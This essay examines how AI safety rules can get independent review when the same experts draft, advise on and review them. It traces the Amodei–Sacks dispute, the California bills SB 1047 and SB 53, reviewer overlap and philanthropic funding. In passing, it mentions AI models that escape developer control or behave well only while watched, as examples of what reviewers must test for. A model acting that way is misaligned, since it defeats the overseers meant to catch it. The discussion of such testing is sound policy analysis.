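# Independent review of AI safety policy when the same experts write the rules

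## Why the people who write AI safety rules are often the people able to review them

In an independent review of AI safety policy, people who did not write a rule and are free to criticise it examine the rule and publish what they find. The rule may be a bill, a regulation, a code of practice, an official scientific assessment, a company's own safety policy, or a risk report, in which an AI company argues how dangerous its models are and why. A small group of people does much of the drafting, advising and reviewing. They move between research groups, AI companies and governments, and many share funders. This makes it hard for someone responsible for a rule to find a critic who both understands it and is free to attack it, and hard for an outsider to tell whether the critic was free.

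### A proposal and an accusation

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined federal legislation for companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he named five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the whole industry. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

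Stanton (2026) describes the proposed rules in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or even an internal training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access". The speed limit might be a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put that period at 60 to 90 days.

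David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that a big company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but the many small firms that build custom models can't. He had made the same charge in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, summarised it as the claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would remove start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

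Both men have something to gain. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that the company is asking to slow a race it is currently winning. Sacks is a venture capitalist (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026), and venture capitalists make money from young companies of the kind he says the rules would hurt. He also advises a president who has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax.

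None of this settles whether the proposal is good. An established company can back a rule because it burdens rivals, and the rule can still prevent accidents. An investor can oppose the rule to protect a portfolio and still be right about its costs. We can learn little about a proposal from people's motives, as an earlier Anthropic text shows. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's story, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also override some state AI laws.

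Sacks thought the draft reached too far. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought it did far too little, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Hashim's explanation was that Anthropic's business interests had won. So one critic saw commercial self-interest behind a bill that was too strict, and another saw it behind the same bill for being too lax. A theory of motive that fits both can't tell anyone which it is. (Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported.)

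A third person could check the useful part of the dispute, such as Sacks's objection to the threshold. The October draft counts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of total arithmetic) as a frontier model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Amodei had said in August that Anthropic tries to favour rules that slow the leaders and spare smaller firms, with exemptions based on revenue, training costs or how advanced a model is. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks conceded that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable" for true frontier companies.

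On the scope of the rules, the two positions are closer than the insults suggest, and much of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold. Sacks is probably right that a fixed threshold catches more firms every year, because computing gets cheaper. But in its June framework, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic expects the computing needed for a *dangerous* model to fall as well, and proposes a yearly review of the criteria for that reason. If that expectation is correct, the rule may need to catch smaller developers. Whether it should depends on what a model trained at 10²⁵ operations can do and what compliance would cost its maker, not on either man's finances.

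More fundamentally, Sacks would rather let product liability discipline the companies than set up an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei wants both liability and an approval regime, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage and agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A reviewer would have to ask whether the threat of lawsuits changes companies' behaviour before a catastrophe or only after one, and whether a company could pay for the damage.

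The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a review of a governance proposal by OpenAI that addresses only the text. The institute found that OpenAI had specified the structural parts, especially the override of state law, far more fully than the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the institutions that would do the assessing. Anyone can check that finding against the proposal, whatever they think of OpenAI or the institute.

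### Why there are so few people to ask

A reviewer has to judge whether a given test would reveal that a model can escape its developer's control, and whether 60 days is long enough to run it. People who have trained or tested large models are much better placed to do that than people who have only read about them, and most opportunities to get that experience are inside a few companies.

Some AI models are available only inside the companies that build them, so reviewers without access are judging rules for systems they have never seen. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. They also report that Anthropic disclosed an attack on new encryption standards that unreleased Claude models had found. Outsiders learned about the attack from the company.

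Computing power is the next obstacle, since few universities have enough to train comparable models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in a 2023 *Science* paper that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Over roughly the same period, researchers moved to industry for its computing power and salaries. They also found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

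People also join AI companies for reasons besides pay. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He offers this as evidence that good conduct spreads between companies, and it may be. It also means that a company with a reputation for safety hires people who would otherwise make good outside critics of its safety.

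Governments then recruit or borrow experts from the same group. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new testing centre, the AI Safety Institute, later called CAISI. He had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, then founded a non-profit that tested companies' models for dangerous abilities. Few people seemed better qualified for the job or more closely tied to the field.

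A career of this kind can pass through five roles:

- A **researcher** develops the tests and the arguments about risk.
- A member of a **company's policy staff** turns them into a safety framework and presents it to legislators.
- An **adviser** tells a minister or a committee which risks to take seriously.
- A **drafter** puts the advice into legal text.
- An **evaluator** checks whether a company has complied.

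Experts who change employers bring useful knowledge with them. They may also own shares in a former employer, be bound by a confidentiality agreement, have friends there, hope to go back, or have a past position to defend. Someone who designed a test in 2023 and reviews a law built on that test in 2026 is partly reviewing their own work. This can happen without bad faith, and that person may be the best reviewer available.

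Critics come from the same careers. When the Associated Press asked in September what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings, one of the sharper answers came from Sarah Shoker, a fellow at Berkeley who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. That job ties her to the industry and is also the reason her opinion is worth having.

### What a reviewer has to be independent of

A reviewer is *independent* if they can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing money, position or access to people who want a different one. Independence depends on the reviewer's situation rather than their character, so even an honest reviewer is not independent if the company can cancel their contract.

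A *conflict of interest* is a tie, financial or otherwise, that could bias a person's judgement on the matter under review, whether or not it does. Saying that Sacks or Amodei has one describes his position and doesn't require proof that his judgement is biased. *Regulatory capture* is a much stronger claim. It means that industry influence has led to rules that serve private interests at the public's expense, so whoever alleges it has to show both the influence and the harm. People in this debate often allege capture when they have shown only a conflict of interest.

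Most people take independence to mean **independence from industry**. The classic text on regulation that lacks it is George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Stigler, an economist at Chicago, wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A firm has much at stake in a single rule, while each voter has very little at stake and no reason to study it, so the firm is the one that organises. Stigler listed control over the entry of new rivals among the things an industry wants from the state, which is close to what Sacks alleges.

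But Stigler qualified his claim with "as a rule". He accepted that governments also impose regulation on industries that don't want it, and he tested his theory on particular cases, such as state limits on the weight of trucks. He also thought that politics tends to give small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market, which fits poorly with the story of a large company writing rules to crush start-ups. His theory is a good reason to look for capture in an AI bill, but it can't show that the bill contains any. Kevin Wei and colleagues have since interviewed AI policy experts about the ways industry gains such influence, and lobbying is only one of them.

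Independence from government gets less attention. A state evaluator can lose a post over an unwelcome finding, and the removal of CAISI's director shows how insecure such posts are. An outside evaluator may need the next government contract. Officials also use experts' names to protect decisions, which has little to do with learning from the experts.

Sheila Jasanoff described how this works in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to US agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. The questions that reached those advisers were seldom purely scientific, and they usually had to be answered with incomplete knowledge, on short deadlines and under threat of a lawsuit. Advisers and officials negotiated which questions counted as science and which as policy, and whatever they classed as science became harder for others to challenge. The October draft's figure of 50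 people killed or seriously injured raises the same problem. An expert can estimate how likely a model is to cause such harm, but expertise in machine learning can't establish that 50 is the right number rather than 10. The 60- to 90-day wait also mixes science and policy, since it depends on how long good tests take and on how much delay is worth accepting. A review that doesn't separate the technical questions from the political ones lets technical experts decide both without anyone noticing.

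**Independence from a shared outlook** is the hardest kind to secure, because disclosure forms don't record a person's outlook. In the standard account, published in 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Haas mostly admired such networks. He thought they helped governments cooperate on problems that officials did not understand, such as protecting the ozone layer.

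People in AI safety tend to believe that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe, that tests of a model's abilities give useful warning, and that governments should require those tests. They may be right about all of this. But reviewers who share these beliefs may also overlook the same questions. Hashim and Mowshowitz criticize Anthropic severely, but both mostly ask whether the company's proposals are strong enough for the danger. Shoker, another critic of Anthropic, asks whether this danger should come first when militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Reviewers who shared Hashim's starting point could criticize a bill harshly and never raise Shoker's question.

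That is *correlated error*, the tendency of reviewers with the same training, employers or funders to make the same mistakes. A little statistics shows how expensive it is. Suppose *n* reviewers each estimate some risk, each with an error variance of σ², and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

If the reviewers' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), ten reviewers cut the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.5, ten reviewers cut it only to 0.55 of the original, about as well as 1.8 unrelated reviewers would. A hundred such reviewers would still do worse than two unrelated ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but with any sizeable correlation, after the first few reviewers, adding a different kind of reviewer helps more than adding another of the same kind.

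Haas also argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. A commissioner can use this as a test by asking prospective reviewers what result would change their mind about the rule, since someone who can't name one is probably there as an advocate.

### Competence against independence

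Whoever commissions a review therefore has to trade expertise against independence. Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company, taken money from the field's few large philanthropic funders or advised on an earlier rule removes most of the people who could spot a useless test. The rule's writers can then dismiss the remaining reviewers as uninformed, sometimes correctly. If no one is excluded, the reviewers understand the rule very well, but they also know which findings would make them lose a job, a grant or access to a company's systems.

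Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia whom Stanton interviewed, wants "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Over ten years, the answer is surely to train more experts and pay them with money from outside those companies, but that does not help anyone who has to review a bill by March.

A safety rule raises several questions, and they don't all require the same scarce knowledge. An economist with no connection to AI can work out what a 10²⁵ threshold would cost a firm of forty people. A lawyer can say whether the October draft makes a dangerous release harder to block. Specialists in aviation or drug safety know a lot about how companies behave around inspectors. For these questions, a commissioner can insist on complete independence and lose little. For narrow technical questions, such as whether a test would catch a model that behaves well only while someone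 is watching, people with ties may be the only ones able to answer. The commissioner then has to manage those ties and make sure the reviewers don't all share the same ones.

In practice the work runs in this order:

1. Find out who wrote the rule. The name on the cover is often not the person who supplied the wording, and nobody can pick an independent reviewer without knowing whom the reviewer must be independent of.
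2. Trace the money behind the writers and the likely reviewers, including grants that reach both through the same funder.
3. Have everyone declare their interests, and decide in advance which ties require a person to step aside (recusal) and which only need disclosure.
4. Choose reviewers for the questions at hand and for their differences from one another, and pay them in a way that does not depend on the answer or on the goodwill of the rule's authors.
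5. Charge some of them with building the strongest case against the rule. Polite comments from colleagues rarely amount to one.
6. Before the work starts, secure in writing their access to the models and documents they need, and their right to publish.
7. Make the writers answer each serious objection in public, by changing the text or by explaining why they won't.

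## Finding out who wrote a rule and how they are connected

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, put his name to both of California's main attempts to regulate frontier AI. Other people supplied much of the content. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which backed the first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, credits three co-sponsors with many of its specifics. (In Congress a sponsor is a legislator. In California it is usually an outside group that proposes a bill, helps to write it and lobbies for it.)

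California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down and later obtain outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked three scholars to report on what the state should do instead. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. State Senator Scott Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, partly on the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

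### Building the list

The procedure is clerical, and most of it needs no knowledge of AI.

1. List everyone who drafted, sponsored, advised on or testified about the rule. Include legislative staff, and opponents who won changes.
2. Record each person's employers, offices and co-authors over the past four years. (The US National Science Foundation uses 48 months when it screens reviewers for shared papers.)
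3. Do the same for the reviewers, and mark anyone who is on both lists.
4. Divide the number of reviewers tied to a drafter by the number of reviewers, and write down which ties you counted.
5. Note what each person had already said in public about the rule or its predecessor.

Bill files are the place to begin. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, which members received before a hearing that June, names the bill's three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research non-profit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

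The committee also helped draft the bill. It proposed removing an exemption for models that their developers certified as harmless, requiring audits, and putting the new regulator under a five-member board. In the same document, it called the result "a strong framework for effective oversight" and assured members that the requirements "are not onerous". So legislators got their assessment of the bill from people who had just rewritten part of it. The committee disclosed its changes openly, and it is useful to have staff who know a bill well enough to repair it. But their analysis should not count as outside review.

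The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill but helped to make it stricter, presumably without wanting to. It had pointed out that developers couldn't certify a model before training it, because the tests need a trained model. The committee quoted this objection and removed the exemption.

Opponents changed SB 53 far more. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill's narrowing to meet "opposition concerns" included these changes:

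- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally became confidential.
- The revenue at which the strictest duties begin rose from $100 million to $500 million.

The committee did not record who asked for which change. This is the biggest gap in the file, since a reader can easily identify the sponsors but not who removed the audits. A records request may not help, because California's open-records law for the legislature exempts most correspondence with individual members.

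When a rule's drafters aren't named, its wording can show where a provision came from. SB 1047 and SB 53 both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is also the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" and $500 million of damage. SB 53 refers to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, and Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, used the same numbers in its October draft of a federal bill. A match like this shows that text was carried over from one rule to the next, but not who first chose the numbers. Someone who helped write SB 53 would therefore be a poor choice to review the threshold in the federal draft.

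### Who appears at more than one stage

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists the working group's 23 authors and the 24 people who reviewed its draft. The table below combines those names with information from the two bill files and public statements from the time. A dash means only that these records show no role.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | Working group's report (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
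|---|---|---|---|
| Encode Justice | Sponsor | – | Sponsor |
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | – | Sponsor |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments | Welcomed the draft | Supporter |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | Supporter | Reviewer | – |
| Lawrence Lessig, law professor | Supporter | Reviewer | – |
| Fei-Fei Li, AI scientist | Critic | Co-leader | – |
| AI Alliance, founded by IBM and Meta | Opponent | Commented on the draft | – |
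| California Chamber of Commerce | Opponent | – | Opponent unless amended |
| University of California | – | Employer of a co-leader and ten reviewers | Supporter |

Several of these entries come from outside the bill files. Wiener's office (California Senate District 11) listed Bengio among the leading scientists backing SB 1047. Lessig and Bengio also signed an open letter, quoted by KQED, that called the bill "remarkably light-touch". Li attacked the bill in a *Fortune* article. The AI Alliance's objection appears in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Its comments on the working group's draft are in its own *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

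The Center for AI Safety Action Fund dropped out as a sponsor after 2024, and the Secure AI Project took its place. Comparing only the organisations would overstate the change, because it would miss two people with ties to the center or its action fund. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, had earlier written a paper with Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, who held a stake in an AI safety company while SB 1047 was pending. Nathan Calvin, the action fund's senior policy counsel in 2024, worked on SB 53 as general counsel of Encode.

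SB 53's registered opponents were more likely than its registered supporters to have taken the same side on SB 1047. Of the 39 organisations that the committee listed as supporting SB 1047 in June 2024, only ten reappear among the supporters of SB 53. Many of the new supporters are unions, parents' groups and children's advocates with no obvious connection to AI safety research. All nine organisations that opposed SB 53, including those that would have accepted it with amendments, had also opposed SB 1047.

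Lists of a bill's supporters and opponents need checking before anyone counts the names. Encode appears three times among SB 53's supporters under slightly different names, and the committee warned that some groups may not have updated their positions since the latest amendments. The lists also leave out groups that take a position later. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears in the June 2024 lists for SB 1047. Anthropic requested amendments in July, and OpenAI opposed the bill in August.

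The University of California supported SB 53 and could gain from it. The law asks the state to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably within the university, and lets the university accept private donations for it. The law also drew on a report that one of the university's deans had co-led. In a 2024 letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported SB 1047, warned that private money for the cluster would probably come from the companies being regulated and could encourage regulatory capture. The tie is weak for most individuals, since a Berkeley law professor who reviewed the report gains little or nothing from a computing cluster, but it is stronger for the university.

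### Counting the overlap

How many of the working group's 24 reviewers had a tie to an author? It depends heavily on what counts as a tie.

| Tie to an author of the report | Reviewers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the college whose dean co-led the report | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Works at the university of a co-leader | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Works at the university of any author | 15 of 24 | 63% |
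| Either of these, or has recently written a paper with an author | At least 18 of 24 | At least 75% |

Ten of the fifteen are at Berkeley, four at Harvard and one at Stanford. The four at Harvard count only because one senior adviser, Jonathan Zittrain, has a post there as well as at the Carnegie Endowment. The bottom row is a minimum, and a search through all 24 publication lists would probably find more. Two papers from 2024 alone add three names. Arvind Narayanan had written about open AI models with five of the report's authors, and Bengio and Gillian Hadfield had written about extreme risks with Dawn Song.

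An overlap share quoted without its counting rule can therefore make the same review look fairly independent or hardly independent at all. The 63% is a reasonable headline figure because anyone can reproduce it from two pages of the report. But the smallest number matters most for independence in this report's sense, because Jennifer Chayes, one of the three co-leaders, was dean of a Berkeley college to which four of the reviewers belonged, and a dean can affect a colleague's position.

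Even there, reviewers depend on the dean to different degrees. Susan Graham had retired from teaching, and Pamela Samuelson also had a post in the law school. Ion Stoica co-founded the software company Databricks and hardly depends on a dean's goodwill, but he has a commercial interest in how states regulate AI models. The acknowledgements list him only by his university post. They list Helen Toner by her Georgetown research centre, although she had sat on OpenAI's board, and give no affiliation for Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI five months before the draft appeared. A count of ties between reviewers and drafters would miss these ties between reviewers and the industry.

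The overlap share also does not measure disagreement, so the procedure includes a note of earlier positions. Li had argued publicly that SB 1047 would harm research and small developers. Her working group then took comments from two of the bill's best-known supporters, Bengio and Lessig. Their inclusion is a better sign of a serious review than a low overlap share would have been. But the reviewers were nearly all academics or policy researchers, and none listed a union, start-up or civil-rights group as an employer. Such groups could send comments through a public form, as the AI Alliance did.

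### What the other records miss

For American federal rules, the next source is the lobbying register. Lobbyists must report their clients, the issues they worked on and any senior government post they held in the past 20 years, so the register shows many moves from government into lobbying. It omits people whose lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their time working for a client, which leaves out most executives and many policy staff. It doesn't record what anyone asked for, and neither does California's register, which lists the bills lobbied on and the money spent.

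Trade associations also make it harder to see who influenced a rule, because the record lists the association but not its members. Two European interviewees in a study by Kevin Wei and colleagues, discussed below, thought that large companies have more say than small ones over the associations' positions.

Financial disclosure forms cover officials better than they cover outside advisers, and a form can be accurate and still leave readers with the wrong impression. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes an official named Buchanan whose salary Georgetown University continued to pay while he worked in the Biden administration. The government reimbursed the university every month. The newspaper established this from documents it had obtained, and a list of White House job titles would not have shown it. (Who funded his research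 centre is a question for the next section.)

Some ties don't appear in any register. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer in September 2026 to oversee policy across the Northeast. Her career history would show that she had been chief of staff of the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, but not that she is the daughter of the Senate minority leader. Press coverage is often the only source for family ties and friendships, and reporters mainly look for them when famous people are involved.

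### What researchers know about channels of influence

A map of ties shows where influence is possible. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines which methods companies actually use, based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up as an important method in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and academic capture, in which industry money and computing power steer research, in 10. Companies' control over information about their own systems came up in nine.

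SB 53 shows how agenda-setting can work. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies publishing voluntary safety practices that then become the starting point for regulation. California Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to codify the voluntary commitments of companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, thought large companies may want such a law because it costs them little and forces competitors up to the same level. But a cautious legislator might choose the same approach because duties that companies already perform are clearly feasible, which is a good reason.

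The researchers found their experts through institutions, published lists, web searches and people they knew. They sought a mix of backgrounds and interviewed two people from Congress, five from academia and research, and ten from civil society, four of them in Europe. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so they did not hear from the people who do the lobbying. They also showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered, which may have raised the count for any mechanism listed. "Fifteen of 17" measures how widely these experts shared a concern in early 2024, not how often agenda-setting changes a law.

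In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and searched 100 news articles for them by hand, finding 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over public debate, with arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation", and "elusion of law", their term for violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

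The choice of articles explains some of this. Birhane and colleagues used articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Companies argue publicly at such events and journalists quote them, so public arguments fill the sample. A quiet request to delete an audit clause from a state bill would rarely make the news. Breaking copyright law also isn't capture unless the company distorts the law or its enforcement. The taxonomy is a good checklist for someone searching a bill file. But the 249 instances don't measure how much of AI regulation is captured, and I would give them much less weight than the paper's call to treat capture as an emergency implies.

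By 3 August 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had found 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had gone to the AI industry. The project, a watchdog group, searched for former officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards, then checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It defines the industry broadly, including chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI.

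Since the project looked for people who had made the move, its list can't show how common the move is. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts. If all 98 people had held one, they would be about one appointee in forty, and nobody can say whether that is a lot without figures for banking or defence. The tracker is also designed to cover a single administration, so Jessica Schumer's Obama-era job would not put her on it, and the Revolving Door Project follows President Trump's AI advisers separately in its "AI Villains Tracker". The group is open about its view. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), published in its newsletter, calls the revolving door a tool for winning lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The list is still useful for looking up a particular person, but many senior officials did not work on AI rules while in office, so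 that needs to be checked next.

### From ties to capture

Wei and colleagues call a policy regulatory capture only if companies influenced it and it is harmful, so a good rule that companies lobbied for does not count. By this standard, most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

SB 53 meets half of the definition, since companies and their trade associations plainly influenced it. It is harder to tell whether the result harmed the public. The bill's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that it spared small developers of dangerous models. It therefore fits badly with Sacks's account of large firms writing rules to keep small ones out. The list of cuts fits much better with companies weakening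 the rules that bind them. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also raised this worry more often, and only three of the 17 interviews touched on the use of AI policy to hold back competitors.

If companies got the audits removed, the public was probably worse off than under the earlier draft, since the working group had stressed independent evaluation. It was probably no worse off than with no law, which was a real possibility because the governor had vetoed the last bill. The answer also depends on the law's purpose, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The record supports a charge of heavy industry influence on SB 53, but not one of capture, which would require showing what the missing audits would have caught.

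Ties can narrow the range of people who get heard even when everyone involved is sincere. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. A common reply to any map of ties is that the people on it simply agree with each other. Bengio didn't need a sponsor to tell him that advanced AI is dangerous, and academics at Berkeley and Stanford may favour transparency because the evidence supports it. This is a fair reply to an accusation of bad faith, but a weaker one to a worry about influence. The sensible test is whether qualified people who disagree also got posts, grants and invitations to review.

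Industry interests sometimes warn of capture in order to defeat regulation, which some people call *reverse regulatory capture*. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these warnings are sincere when they come from companies that stand to gain. Scholars also warn of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate AI may expose the public to capture, because they must rely on the dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk as part of a case against a central AI regulator, and adds that capture need not involve corruption, since regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know more. Its author, Dean Ball, later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so he also belongs on a list of rule-writers.

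That doesn't make the argument wrong. Regulators' dependence on companies for knowledge is a real problem. But it can also lead to weak rules or none, so it isn't only a reason not to regulate. Anyone who distrusts a company because it asks for rules should equally distrust an investor who asks for none.

Looking up what people said before they had money at stake can help, but a founder's old opinions are a poor guide to what the company will later lobby for. Sam Altman called for the regulation of advanced AI in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

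In March 2026, David Sacks told his followers to guess where Biden's AI staff had gone to work as soon as the administration ended, and answered, "Anthropic." MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported his remarks with approval. The claim was true of some of the staff. The Daily Beast names Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser who had also been the first director of the AI Safety Institute. The institute agreed with Anthropic in 2024 to test the company's models.

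Her move is a good reason to review the institute's decisions about Anthropic while she was in charge. To show capture, Sacks would need to identify one of those decisions and show that the company or the prospect of a job there influenced it, and that it harmed the public.

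## Tracing the money behind the experts

Ben Buchanan, whose salary Georgetown University kept paying while he was a White House official, came from the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supplied almost all of CSET's funding. It gave the centre $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic.

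So a government official is connected, in a few steps, to an early investor in an AI company. Anyone choosing a reviewer for a rule that Buchanan worked on would want to know about this connection, because an expert from a different institution may well have the same donors. The connection doesn't show that anyone told Buchanan what to think, and CSET says that it alone decides what to research and recommend.

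### Where to look

The first step is to identify the expert's employer and who pays it. Many funders publish their grants. Open Philanthropy's database listed each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. *Trace*, which the grant platform Manifund launched in August 2026, combines public records of more than 4,900 AI safety grants, worth $3.5 billion, from over 800 funders.

These databases are incomplete. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists large grants that Coefficient has announced but that are missing from Coefficient's database, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. If a search for a reviewer's employer finds nothing, the next step is to ask the employer about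 its funding.

American tax filings fill some of the gaps. A private foundation's return, Form 990-PF, is public and lists its grants, investments and large donors. An ordinary charity also lists the grants it makes, but can keep its donors' names out of the public copy. It is therefore easier to start with a foundation and trace its grants to an expert than to start with the expert and look for the funder. The returns often come out more than a year after the money moved, and a donor who gives through a limited liability company doesn't have to file such a return.

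Fellowships need a separate check because a fellow's job title shows the office they work in but often not who pays them. The check involves looking up the fellowship's sponsor, then the sponsor's own funders.

The last step is to trace the donor's shares, for which the records are poor. American securities filings reveal a private investor's stake in a listed company only when it is large, usually above 5%, so most of the evidence comes from the press and from donors themselves. In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which confirmed the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient said it wanted to keep its policy funding independent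 of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect. This is a good rule that other funders could copy, but it doesn't cover everything a donor owns. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that he suspects Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, have a lot of their wealth tied to AI.

A useful record of each grant includes its size, its share of the employer's budget and its end date. A small grant that comes up for renewal the month after a review may worry a reviewer more than a large one with three years to run.

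### How much money there is

Manifund's bulletin estimates how much the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors it advises |
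| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Swiss non-profit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | More than a dozen donors, none of them AI companies or their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
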